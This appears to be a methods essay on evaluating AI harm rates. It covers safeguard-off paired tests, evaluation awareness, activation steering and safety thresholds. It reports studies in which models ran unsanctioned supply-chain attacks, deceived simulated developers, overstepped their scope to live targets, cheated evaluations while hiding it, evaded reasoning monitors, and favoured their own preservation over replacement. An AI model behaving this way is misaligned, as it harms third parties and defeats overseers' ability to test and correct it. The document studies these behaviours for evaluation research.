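If others might obtain the model's parameters, the assessor also needs to know how the model would behave without refusal training, which is harder to define than how it would behave without a filter. The assessor could test the model as it was before any of the training that made it an assistant. But as Millière notes, such a model may respond to a question by repeating it, so its low rate of useful recipes would be misleading. The assessor could instead test a version that the developer trained to be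 helpful but not to refuse, or train the finished model on a fixed number of harmful examples, as someone who had copied it might do. Each procedure tests a different model and may give a different figure.

The assessor also has to limit the amount of retraining. Manley and Wasserman make a related point about defining dispositions by ideal conditions. Turyn gives the example of a piece of paper, which would break if dropped under the ideal conditions for its breaking but isn't fragile. With enough harmful examples, a developer could probably teach even a model that knows no chemistry to write poison recipes. A retraining result is therefore informative only if the assessor reports the number of examples, their content, and the amount of computation used.

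## Measuring behaviour that a safeguard or the test itself suppresses

An assessor can find out what a filter blocks by switching it off and repeating the test. This doesn't work when a model behaves differently because it detects a test, since every condition the assessor creates is part of one. The harmful behaviour might then be missing from all the results and still appear in ordinary use.

### Running a test with and without the safeguard

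When a safeguard can be turned off, the most informative design is a paired test, in which the assessor runs each condition once with the safeguard on and once with it off. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, attempts 1,000 tasks with a filter and the same 1,000 without it. If it does something harmful in 60 tasks without the filter and in 3 with it, the rate is 6% for the model alone and 0.3% for the service, which includes the filter. Under these conditions, the filter reduces the rate of harmful behaviour by 95%.

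Running an agent's tasks only with the filter off, then multiplying the result by the share of harmful steps the filter usually misses, takes less work but can overestimate or underestimate how many attacks would succeed with the filter on. An attack with ten steps gives the filter ten chances to intervene, so a filter that catches only 30% of harmful steps would let through about 3% of attacks if its errors were independent, and the estimate would be too high. But an agent may also respond to a block by trying another route, perhaps one the filter doesn't recognise, which could make the estimate too low.

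### The UK AI Security Institute's tests in 2026

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested the model before its release with its cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block such activity, turned off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

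The attacks involved deceiving simulated software developers and went beyond the task AISI had set. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the permitted targets to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

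Help Net Security gives no rate for the same runs with the classifiers on, so the test measures the model rather than the product. If the classifiers never make an attack more likely, the product's rate in this simulation is between 0 and 29.2%. It would be about 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 95% of attacks, but this test doesn't measure what share they stop.

The 29.2% also depends on the tasks. OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rankings can be right, because OpenAI's simulation mostly contained ordinary work, while the other gave the models an opportunity to attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that even in OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received more flags than its predecessor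 for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Switching off safeguards can expose people outside the test to harm. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. Neither model was commercially available in the tested configuration, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

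The programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising, because AISI had disabled the classifiers and given the agents internet access. Those conditions are a good reason not to treat the 10 runs as a forecast for the commercial services. But OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, so the test still shows what these models sometimes do when little more than an instruction restrains them.

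Another AISI test, with results published in December 2026, measured capability instead. AISI told models to take control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the runs were independent, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% lower limit of about 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this simulation. Because the models were following instructions, the figure does not measure how often they would attack a network unasked.

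It is also a poor estimate of what a criminal could do with the product. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security team responded to the attack, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish news site TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If the model's parameters also changed before release, testers would need to repeat both halves of a paired test on the final version.

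### Why recognition of a test is harder to remove

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Assessors cannot turn it off as they can a filter, and they may not know whether it is present. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests, and also reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

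A model that recognises a test may hold back harmful behaviour (a mask), or it may attack a target only because it has noticed that the target is simulated (a mimic). AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September test. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2% could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of how often the model would attack real targets with its classifiers off.

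The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions one in its answers or written reasoning. This misses any recognition the model doesn't mention, so researchers have also begun to look for it in the model's internal state.

### Internal signals and stated awareness

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for two kinds of text tend to lie in different parts of this space, the direction from one group to the other separates them, and a text's position along that direction is its score.

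Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this method on six open-weight models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. To find the direction, they wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the text suggested a real user or an evaluation, then averaged the difference in activations over the pairs at every layer. They then scored other prompts, including real requests from WildChat and questions from MASK, a test of honesty.

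In all six models, the direction separated real requests from test questions at some layer. At the best layer, a randomly chosen real request scored closer to ordinary use than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two Olmo models already had this separation before their developers trained them to act as assistants, so testing a model early in training is not guaranteed to avoid the separation.

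The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no stated awareness of a test) to 3 (changing strategy because of it). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored 2 or 3. They instructed GPT-5.4 to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may have hidden some borderline cases.

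The internal score also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two scores stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they put the cases in the same order. In four of the six models, the direction did no better on this measure than random directions.

This result is partly due to how rare the statements were. When almost every answer scores 0, even a perfect internal signal can't produce a high correlation. If each answer counts separately, the highest possible correlation is about 0.4 for the model that mentioned tests most often and about 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. The study gives good evidence that a model's silence doesn't mean it failed to recognise the test, but weaker evidence that the internal signal and the statements are unrelated.

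WildChat requests and MASK questions also differ in topic, style and length, so a direction that separates them might track one of those differences instead. Heidari and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the prompts in each of their 16 pairs matched in topic, style and length. Reading the internal signal cannot show that a model uses the distinction when it answers, so they also changed the signal.

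### Activation steering

In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, without changing its parameters. If the direction points from ordinary use towards tests, adding it should make the model process the text more as if it came from a test, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Researchers also choose how much of the direction to add or subtract, which is called the strength.

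Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models. Steering towards the test side raised the average score for stated awareness by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering the other way did not consistently lower it, as expected when the score started close to zero. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and many combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers. The experiment shows that the direction can influence what a model writes about being tested, but it did not measure whether the models became more or less harmful.

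*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measures an unwanted behaviour across 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario gives the model benchmark scores for an AI system already in use and a slightly better replacement, and asks whether to switch. The model answers once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement, with the same scores both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends against the switch as the current system but for it as the replacement.

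Most of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. Some models also generated text about possibly being in a test, so their rates could be even higher in ordinary use. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues steered two models in both directions and searched their answers for phrases such as "this is a test".

| Model | Steering | Self-preservation rate | Answers mentioning a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | None | 56.7% | 0.8% |
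| | Away from awareness | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| | Towards awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | None | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| | Away from awareness | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| | Towards awareness | 27.0% | 1.3% |

If awareness of being tested had been suppressing the behaviour, steering the models away from that awareness should have made the behaviour more frequent, but it did not in either model. Migliarini and colleagues fairly conclude that they have no evidence of systematic distortion, although the check was weak. Only 0.8% of Nemotron's unsteered answers mentioned a test, so if awareness affected only those answers, steering had almost no suppression to remove. It is unknown whether steering also reduced awareness that the answers didn't mention.

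Nemotron's lower rate after steering towards awareness suggests that recognising a test can suppress self-preservation, even if it seldom did so in the original runs. But the steering may merely have confused the models. A model that answered at random would recommend against the switch half the time in each role, which gives a self-preservation rate of 25%, so confusion would push the rates towards 25%. Nemotron's rate moved in that direction, and both steered rates for Qwen3-30B-Thinking are close to 25%.

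In the same study, a different kind of damage had a similar effect. Storing the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with much less precision lowered its self-preservation rate from 66% to 42%. Chance could also explain the result for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, because its unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points across repetitions.

The same scenarios can help show whether steering has confused the model. A model that answered at random would show the reverse inconsistency in another 25% of scenarios, recommending its own replacement in the first role and its own rejection in the second. Without steering, Qwen3-30B-Thinking did this in only 1% of scenarios. A sharp rise after steering would suggest that the model was answering at random, while a rate that stayed near 1% would make the steering result much more credible.

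Migliarini and colleagues could not steer two other models that mentioned tests more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in 9.4% of its answers and had a self-preservation rate of 12.7%, which may mean that it has little tendency to preserve itself or that it hid the tendency. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test in 4.1% of its answers and had a rate of 51.1%, so awareness of being tested does not always come with good behaviour.

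### From a higher rate to a masked disposition

On Turyn's analysis, a mask reduces the response while the property underlying the disposition stays in place. Suppose that steering a model away from awareness of being tested raises its rate of harmful output from 2% to 9%. Steering changes the model's internal state, so it may have altered the underlying property as well as removing a mask. The increase therefore does not establish that awareness had masked a disposition.

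Steering may damage the model. A damaged model may fail to recognise harmful requests or make errors that a grader counts as harm. Steering may also create the behaviour being measured. Angell and colleagues made models less likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, and a direction for test awareness might overlap with such a pattern. The 9% would then reflect how the model behaves when its refusals are weakened, a condition that may never occur in ordinary use.

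These explanations predict different results in further experiments:

| Further experiment | If awareness masked the behaviour | If steering damaged the model | If steering created the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer in random directions at the same strength | Little change | Similar rise | Little change |
| Steer towards awareness | Rate falls | Rate probably rises | Rate may fall |
| Give the steered model ordinary tasks | Performs normally | Performs worse | Performs normally |
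| Make the test more realistic, without steering | Rate rises | No rise | No rise |
| Compare with the same requests in ordinary use | Higher rate in use | Similar rate | Similar rate |

Steering the model along random directions shows how much change to expect from disturbing it at all. The random directions need to be applied at the same layer and strength as the awareness direction. If the awareness direction is really no different from 19 random ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of raising the rate of harmful output more than all of them. Heidari and colleagues compared their internal scores with those from random directions, but their main steering results include no such comparison.

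A random direction may not correspond to anything the model uses, so it is a weak control. A stronger control is a direction for an unrelated distinction, such as formal versus informal writing. An assessor who suspects that the steering direction overlaps with refusal can also check whether the steered model refuses fewer harmful requests in prompts that give no hint of a test.

Steering in both directions helps detect damage. If the rate rises when steering in one direction and falls when steering in the other, general confusion is an unlikely cause. If the rate changes the same way in both cases, as it did for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, confusion or chance becomes more likely. The comparison is less useful when the unsteered rate is near zero, because it can barely fall.

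None of the steering controls can fully establish whether steering reveals harmful behaviour that test awareness was masking or creates that behaviour. Steering along a direction that weakens refusals may raise the rate of harmful output, steering the opposite way may lower it, and ordinary performance may stay intact, as would happen with a direction for test awareness. More realistic tests and comparisons with ordinary use are better evidence on this point because they don't intervene on the model's internal state.

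### More realistic tests

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to make a simulation that models could not distinguish from real work. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage AI safety research.

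The researchers started from Petri, in which one model plays the users and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. They found that the first model often created suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so they copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They also used records of AISI's own work with Claude Code as examples of real use.

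When they ran ordinary tasks from those records through their simulation, the Claude models could barely distinguish the results from real work. Shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side, the most accurate model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, and most of the models did worse than chance. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often explaining that these were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real work.

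Souly and colleagues distinguish between awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment and awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but it can't make a request to retrain an AI company's next model look like ordinary programming. The second kind may matter less. If the model would be equally likely to treat real requests of that sort as tests, its behaviour in use would be affected too, and the test could still predict it. This assumption may fail if such requests become common and the model learns to expect them.

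The study found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. The pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

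In Petri, the model running the test can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, and it often does so when the model being tested refuses or mentions a test. This affects these figures, because an assessor who counts only the final version of each conversation will discard many versions in which the tested model showed suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish three measures, based on the final version, on any version, and on the average over all versions.

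### Comparison with behaviour in use

After release, a developer can check whether a model behaves worse with real users than it did in tests. Williams and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real conversations could reveal such suppression. But a higher rate of bad behaviour in use can have other causes. For example, imperfectly simulated tools and software caused most of their largest errors for GPT-5.4.

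Finding no difference is reassuring only if the developer would notice the behaviour in real use. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat, and that models often left this out of their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI reports that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so. The comparison should therefore include what a model did, such as the files it changed, as well as what it wrote about its reasons.

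Some behaviour may also be too rare to compare between tests and monitored use. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it. That situation may not arise in either setting, so a model that behaves well in both could still be disposed to sabotage research.

### Reporting a range

A single rate is misleading when an assessor cannot rule out suppression. The assessor can instead calculate the rate under several assumptions about the model's awareness of the test. Suppose a model produces harmful output in 12 of 3,000 runs and mentions a test in 300 runs, including 2 of the harmful ones.

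| Assumption | Rate |
|---|---|
| Awareness made no difference | 0.40% |
| Without awareness, the 300 runs would have resembled the other 2,700 | 0.37% |
| Awareness caused the 2 harmful outputs and suppressed none | 0.33% |
| Awareness suppressed harmful output in the other 298 runs, and nowhere else | 10.3% |
| Unmentioned awareness may also have suppressed harmful output in any of the other runs | Up to 100% |

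The 10.3% is a worst case, not an estimate, because it assumes that every suspicious run would otherwise have been harmful. The same calculation gives a sabotage range of 0 to 17.1% for the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, and 0 to 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Including sampling error would widen these ranges.

The last row of the table is the most troublesome, because Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that unmentioned awareness is possible in most runs. In that case, the tests alone provide no upper limit, though other evidence can still make high rates less plausible. If a more realistic version of the test cut mentions of a test from 10% of runs to 2% and the rate of harmful output stayed at 0.4%, large-scale suppression would be harder to believe. An assessor can report this as a reason for confidence without presenting it as a statistical limit.

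Sometimes the range is too wide to support any conclusion. Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic system card, describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Declining to give a verdict seems better than presenting a low rate as reassuring. It doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, and the evaluator can still publish the harmful outputs it saw, the number of runs and how often the model mentioned a test. But a rule that withheld verdicts only from models that often mention tests could favour models whose reasoning is hidden. GPT-5 would have passed in AISI's study because its recorded rate of mentioning tests was zero, although nobody outside OpenAI could read the reasoning in which it might have mentioned one. Evaluators who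 adopt such a rule therefore need access to the model's reasoning, and should treat a lack of access as a reason to widen the range.

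## Setting thresholds and comparison classes for "dangerous" and "reliably safe"

An assessor may know a system's weighted proportion quite precisely and still not know whether to call the system dangerous or reliably safe, because people who agree on the measurement can disagree about where those words apply. Assistant A, with an always-on filter that stops 95% of harmful output, delivers harmful output in about 1 of every 6,000 requests. One reader might call that safe because nearly every answer is harmless. Another might call it dangerous because a service with a million requests a month would deliver about 164 harmful outputs.

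### What a proportion has to be suitable for

Manley and Wasserman deliberately left the "suitable" proportion of cases open. In a passage Vetter quotes, they say context sets the standard for "fragile" by fixing the proportion of cases in which a thing would have to break. Vetter objects that they don't explain how context does this, and compares "suitable" with "probably". What counts as probable also varies between conversations, but people's intuitions about it vary together with their intuitions about what happens in most cases, so it is plausible to explain "probably" in terms of "most". People have no similar intuitions about suitable proportions that could support an explanation of "fragile".

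Vetter's first answer is that a proportion is suitable if it makes claims about the disposition true in the right cases. An assessor can't use this answer without already knowing which systems are dangerous. People have dropped glasses for centuries and mostly agree on which ones to call fragile, but they have no such agreement on whether to call a language model dangerous if it gives a poison recipe once in 100,000 requests.

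Vetter sees two ways to resolve the difficulty. One is to explain how context determines the proportion for each disposition. The other, which she prefers, is to drop the trigger from every disposition, which keeps the required proportion uniformly low. She draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who treats "fragile" as a word for possibility, roughly "able to break". This may work for glasses, but nearly every language model can produce harmful text, so an assessor would still have to say how much more than mere possibility "dangerous" requires.

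For AI systems, it is therefore more promising to explain how context sets the proportion, and an assessor can begin by stating the purpose of the label. A proportion that is low enough for a school choosing a homework helper may be too high for a regulator deciding whether to ban a model, or vice versa. The purpose alone doesn't determine a number, but if the purpose is to limit harm, the assessor can derive one from an estimate of the expected harm.

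### "Safe" and "dangerous" in ordinary language

An adjective is gradable if things can have the property it describes to different degrees. It applies to anything that reaches a certain standard on a scale. For words such as "big", the standard depends on the comparison class, the set of things the speaker has in mind, so a small building may be much bigger than a big elephant.

The linguists Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, classify "safe" as a total adjective, which describes the absence of something such as danger, and "dangerous" as a partial adjective, which describes its presence. On their main account, a thing is safe if and only if its degree of danger is no greater than what counts as zero in the context, while the standard for "dangerous" can lie anywhere on the scale of danger.

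Rotstein and Winter draw their evidence from which combinations of words sound natural. People readily say "almost safe" and "slightly dangerous", but "almost dangerous" and "slightly safe" usually sound odd. Rotstein and Winter explain the oddness of "almost dangerous" by proposing that, by default, "dangerous" applies as soon as there is any danger at all, so nothing can be just short of dangerous. The default also explains why "John is not sick; therefore he is healthy" sounds fine, while "John is not tall; therefore he is short" does not.

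Context can override the default. In one of their examples, a speaker calls a road with many bumps "almost dangerous". The road is certainly not safe, but it is not dangerous either, because a careful driver could cope with it.

By default, "dangerous" requires only some danger and "safe" requires none. Context determines how much danger counts as zero and how far above zero "dangerous" begins. Rotstein and Winter illustrate the zero point with a piece of cloth. Someone getting dressed considers it clean if it has no visible spots, while a nurse who needs a bandage considers it clean only if it is sterile. In both cases, the standard depends on what the cloth is for, not on how clean other cloths are, and the same should hold for "safe".

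No bare language model can meet a safety threshold of zero danger, because every possible text has some chance of appearing. Anyone who calls a model safe therefore has to say what level of danger is negligible, and for what purpose. A level suitable for a homework helper may be far too high for a model that helps run a chemistry laboratory.

Rotstein and Winter later loosen their account to cover "completely". A door can be closed without being completely closed, though most speakers see no difference between "straight" and "completely straight". If "safe" works like "closed", a safe system may still be slightly dangerous, and only "completely safe" excludes all danger. Adding "reliably" doesn't settle whether slight danger is allowed, so an assessor who calls a system "reliably safe" should state the highest rate of harmful output that the phrase allows.

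Total adjectives also tend to apply to a group only if they apply to every member. In an example Rotstein and Winter cite from the linguist Youngeun Yoon, the toys in a nursery count as dirty if some of them are dirty, but as clean only if all of them are clean. By analogy, a reader who learns that an assistant's answers are safe may assume they are safe for every type of request. Assistant A gave harmful output in response to only 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests but 30% of adversarial ones, so calling its answers safe based on its overall average would mislead that reader.

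Listing exceptions only partly solves the problem. According to Rotstein and Winter, "The road is safe except for some very dangerous curves" implies that the road is not dangerous. An assessor might similarly call a model safe except for requests disguised as fiction. That may be fair for ordinary users, who seldom make such requests, but attackers can choose to make only such requests, so the exception can cover everything they ask of the model.

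### Between "dangerous" and "reliably safe"

An assessor can set two thresholds and leave a middle region between them. Suppose "dangerous" means a rate of harmful output above 0.001 and "reliably safe" means a rate below 0.00001. The assessor applies a label only if the test results make every rate outside that label's region implausible. The ranges below have a 95% limit at each end, except that the lower limit is zero for a test without failures.

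| Result of independent tests | Plausible rates | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful outputs in 3,000 | 0.0018 to 0.0057 | Dangerous |
| 49 harmful outputs in 300,000 | 0.00013 to 0.00021 | Neither dangerous nor reliably safe |
| None in 1,000 | 0 to 0.003 | Undetermined |
| None in 300,000 | 0 to 0.00001 | Reliably safe |

Assistant A would typically produce about 10 harmful outputs in 3,000 tests without its filter, and about 49 in 300,000 with the filter always on. Like the bumpy road, the filtered assistant has a known rate that lies between the two thresholds. The system with no failures in 1,000 tests could have a true rate in any of the three regions. More tests would help to classify that system, but to make the filtered assistant safe, its developer would have to improve the filter or limit who can use the assistant.

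A report that "testing did not show the system to be dangerous" can easily mislead readers. They may take it to mean that the system is not dangerous, which doesn't follow if the test was too small or the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. They may then conclude that the system is safe, because people treat "safe" and "dangerous" as opposites by default, but 1,000 harmless outputs don't support either inference.

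Developers sometimes report that they have not determined whether a system is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it planned to release. It based this on internal evaluations from the preceding days and on expert assessments. The announcement left open whether Astra had these capabilities. A developer that takes precautions at this stage requires evidence of safety before relaxing them. If it instead waits for proof of danger before taking precautions, it treats an undetermined system as if it were safe.

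### Earlier models and rivals as the comparison class

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor. The comparison is cheap, because they already have the old model's results, and it can show whether a change in training helped. But a better rate than the previous model's is compatible with growing harm. In this invented example, each model has half the rate of the one before:

| Model | Rate of harmful output | Requests per month | Harmful outputs per month |
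|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.004 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Second | 0.002 | 4,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Third | 0.001 | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |

A developer could truthfully call the second and third models "safer than ever" while the number of harmful outputs rose fivefold. The harm could grow even faster if the newer models' harmful outputs contained more useful instructions.

The third model may have reduced the total harm if the extra requests would otherwise have gone to other systems, some of them worse. The comparison with the first model does not show what people would have done without the third.

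Comparing a model with its rivals helps a customer choose among them. But if the comparison also defines "safe", a model's label can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a certificate goes to the safest fifth of models, and Assistant A ranks fourth of five. If the three higher-ranked rivals release versions less safe than A, A receives the certificate although its own rate of harmful output hasn't changed. A company could also improve its model's percentile rank by entering several poor models in the comparison.

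### People and engineered systems as the comparison class

Comparing a model with a person who has a search engine shows how much the model adds to what people can already find. Suppose a search engine would provide equally harmful material for 3,000 of the million requests people send to Assistant A each month. Without its filter, A gives 3,270 harmful outputs. A adds only 270 if these include all 3,000 of the search engine's cases, and up to 3,270 if they include fewer. The assessor therefore has to compare the two request by request, since subtracting the totals could hide most of what A adds.

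This comparison suits information that does damage only when it is new to the person receiving it. It is less relevant to insults, which hurt people even if others have insulted them before. The baseline can also rise over time. If people publish recipes obtained from A, a search engine will find them, and the next model will seem to add less. When several companies release similar models, each can claim that its model adds almost nothing to what the others provide, even if the models together have made poison recipes much easier to get.

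Human professionals are a natural comparison for a model that does professional work. Suppose a pharmacist and a model each give dangerously wrong advice once in 10,000 answers. A pharmacist who answers 1,000 questions a month makes such an error about once in ten months, while a model that answers a million makes about 100 a month. The model makes more errors only because it answers more questions, and 1,000 such pharmacists would also make about 100 a month. If the model replaces them, the expected number of errors stays the same, but if it answers questions that nobody would have asked a pharmacist, the errors are additional.

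Professionals also differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not. A deceptive request that fools one pharmacist may not fool the next, whereas a published jailbreak may work on every copy. The model's failures could therefore come in much larger clusters, even if its average failure rate is the same as the professionals'.

Engineers often set failure targets without reference to competitors. The targets for civil aircraft and British nuclear plants, for example, limited failures per hour of operation or per demand on a safety system. Such a target doesn't become easier to meet when other products get worse. But it doesn't limit total harm, because doubling the number of flights at the same failure rate doubles the expected number of crashes.

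Such targets are hard to apply to language models for two reasons. They are meant for accidental failures, whose conditions arise more or less by chance, while an attacker looks for the conditions in which a model fails. And a target of one failure in a billion is of little use if nobody can collect enough evidence to check it. Engineering is probably still the best model for a safety label, because assessors can base the target on the consequences of failure, but they need separate targets for ordinary use and for attacks.

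### Whether other systems can affect a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues would reject any measurement that depends on a comparison class, because they hold that a disposition belongs to the system itself. They object to item response models partly because a system's score changes when other systems are added to or removed from the test. They consider this problem particularly serious in AI, where assessors compare few systems and many of them are closely related.

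They are right about the elicitation probabilities. The chance that Assistant A gives harmful output under a given condition depends only on A and that condition, and would be the same if Assistant B had never existed. The weighted proportion can depend on other systems when its weights come from actual use, since A's figure might change if B's company closed and its users moved to A. An assessor comparing systems can avoid this by using the same fixed weights for all of them.

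A label can depend on other systems even when the measured quantity does not. Rotstein and Winter imagine that a tall basketball player is someone over 2.00 metres, so John, at 1.98 metres, is almost tall. Among people of average height, he would be tall. His height is the same in both groups, and it can be measured without measuring anyone else. Similarly, "in the safest fifth of current models" can be a true and useful description of A, provided readers don't mistake it for a description of A's disposition alone.

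Voudouris and colleagues count comparability among the basic features of dispositions. They suggest comparing systems by the point at which the probability of a behaviour falls below a critical threshold. For a cyberattack, this could be the number of steps at which the success rate falls below 50%. This number doesn't depend on other systems, but someone has to choose 50% rather than 5%, and then decide how many steps make a system dangerous. Plotting the success rate against the number of steps gives an assessor more information for these choices, but the assessor still has to make them.

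On Vetter's proposal, a fragile thing is one that breaks in more situations than other things do. That may be correct for the everyday word, but if "dangerous" were defined the same way for AI systems, every model could become ten times more likely to produce harmful output without changing which models count as dangerous. This is a strong reason for a label meant to protect people to use a fixed threshold, with the ranking reported separately.

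### A threshold from expected harm

Suppose a regulator decides that a service with 1,000,000 relevant requests a month may deliver at most 10 harmful outputs. The highest acceptable rate is:

> 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001

Neither assistant meets this limit, with or without the filter described earlier:

| System | Harmful outputs per month | Multiple of the limit | Further reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
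| Assistant A, no filter | 3,270 | 327 | 99.7% |
| Assistant A, filter always on | 164 | 16 | 94% |
| Assistant B, no filter | 4,100 | 410 | 99.8% |

The calculation gives A's developer a definite goal, which is to raise the share of harmful outputs the filter stops from 95% to about 99.7%. The figure of 10 a month is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for the service's benefits, and no test of the model can determine it. But people can argue about whether 10 harmful outputs a month is acceptable much more easily than about whether a proportion of 0.00001 is "suitable".

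The acceptable rate of harmful output depends on how much a service is used. If each service is allowed 10 harmful outputs a month, the acceptable rate is 0.001 for a service with 10,000 monthly requests and 0.000001 for one with ten million. A system could therefore lose its "reliably safe" label just because its use grew. Giving every service the same allowance would be a mistake because a hundred services with 10,000 requests each could deliver 1,000 harmful outputs between them, while one service with the same total number of requests could deliver only 10. A regulator can avoid this by setting a total for all services and dividing it according to their use.

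By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.00001 takes about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. With ten samples per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the same bound takes about 1,650,000 outputs.

A system can meet the limit and still be likely to fail such a test. If its true rate is half the limit, 300,000 tests will produce 1.5 harmful outputs on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%. The assessor can reduce this risk by running more tests and allowing a few harmful outputs. At most 5 harmful outputs in about 1,050,000 tests would support the same limit with the same confidence.

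| True rate | Chance of no failures in 300,000 tests | Chance of at most 5 failures in 1,050,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (at the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.000005 (half the limit) | 22% | 57% |
| 0.000001 (a tenth of the limit) | 74% | 99.9% |

The two tests protect the public equally well from a system at the limit, but the longer one is much fairer to a developer whose system is well below that limit. The assessor should choose the number of tests and permitted failures in advance, since someone who keeps testing until the result looks good enough will pass too many unsafe systems.

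### Severity

Harmful outputs differ in how much damage they do, and many do none because nobody acts on them. A regulator can include both facts by setting a limit on expected damage:

> acceptable rate = *H* / (*N* × *q* × *s*)

*H* is the acceptable damage per month, *N* is the number of requests, *q* is the chance that a harmful output leads to damage, and *s* is the amount of damage when it does. With *H* at 10 units and a million requests, the acceptable rate for an output that always does one unit of damage is 0.00001, as before. If a working poison recipe does 1,000 units of damage when someone uses it, and people use one recipe in 100, the acceptable rate is 0.000001. Supporting that rate takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If people used every recipe, the acceptable rate would be 0.00000001, and the number of tests would rise to 300 million.

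The choice of assistant can also depend on whether the threshold limits damage or the number of harmful outputs, as the earlier weighting by severity showed for A and B.

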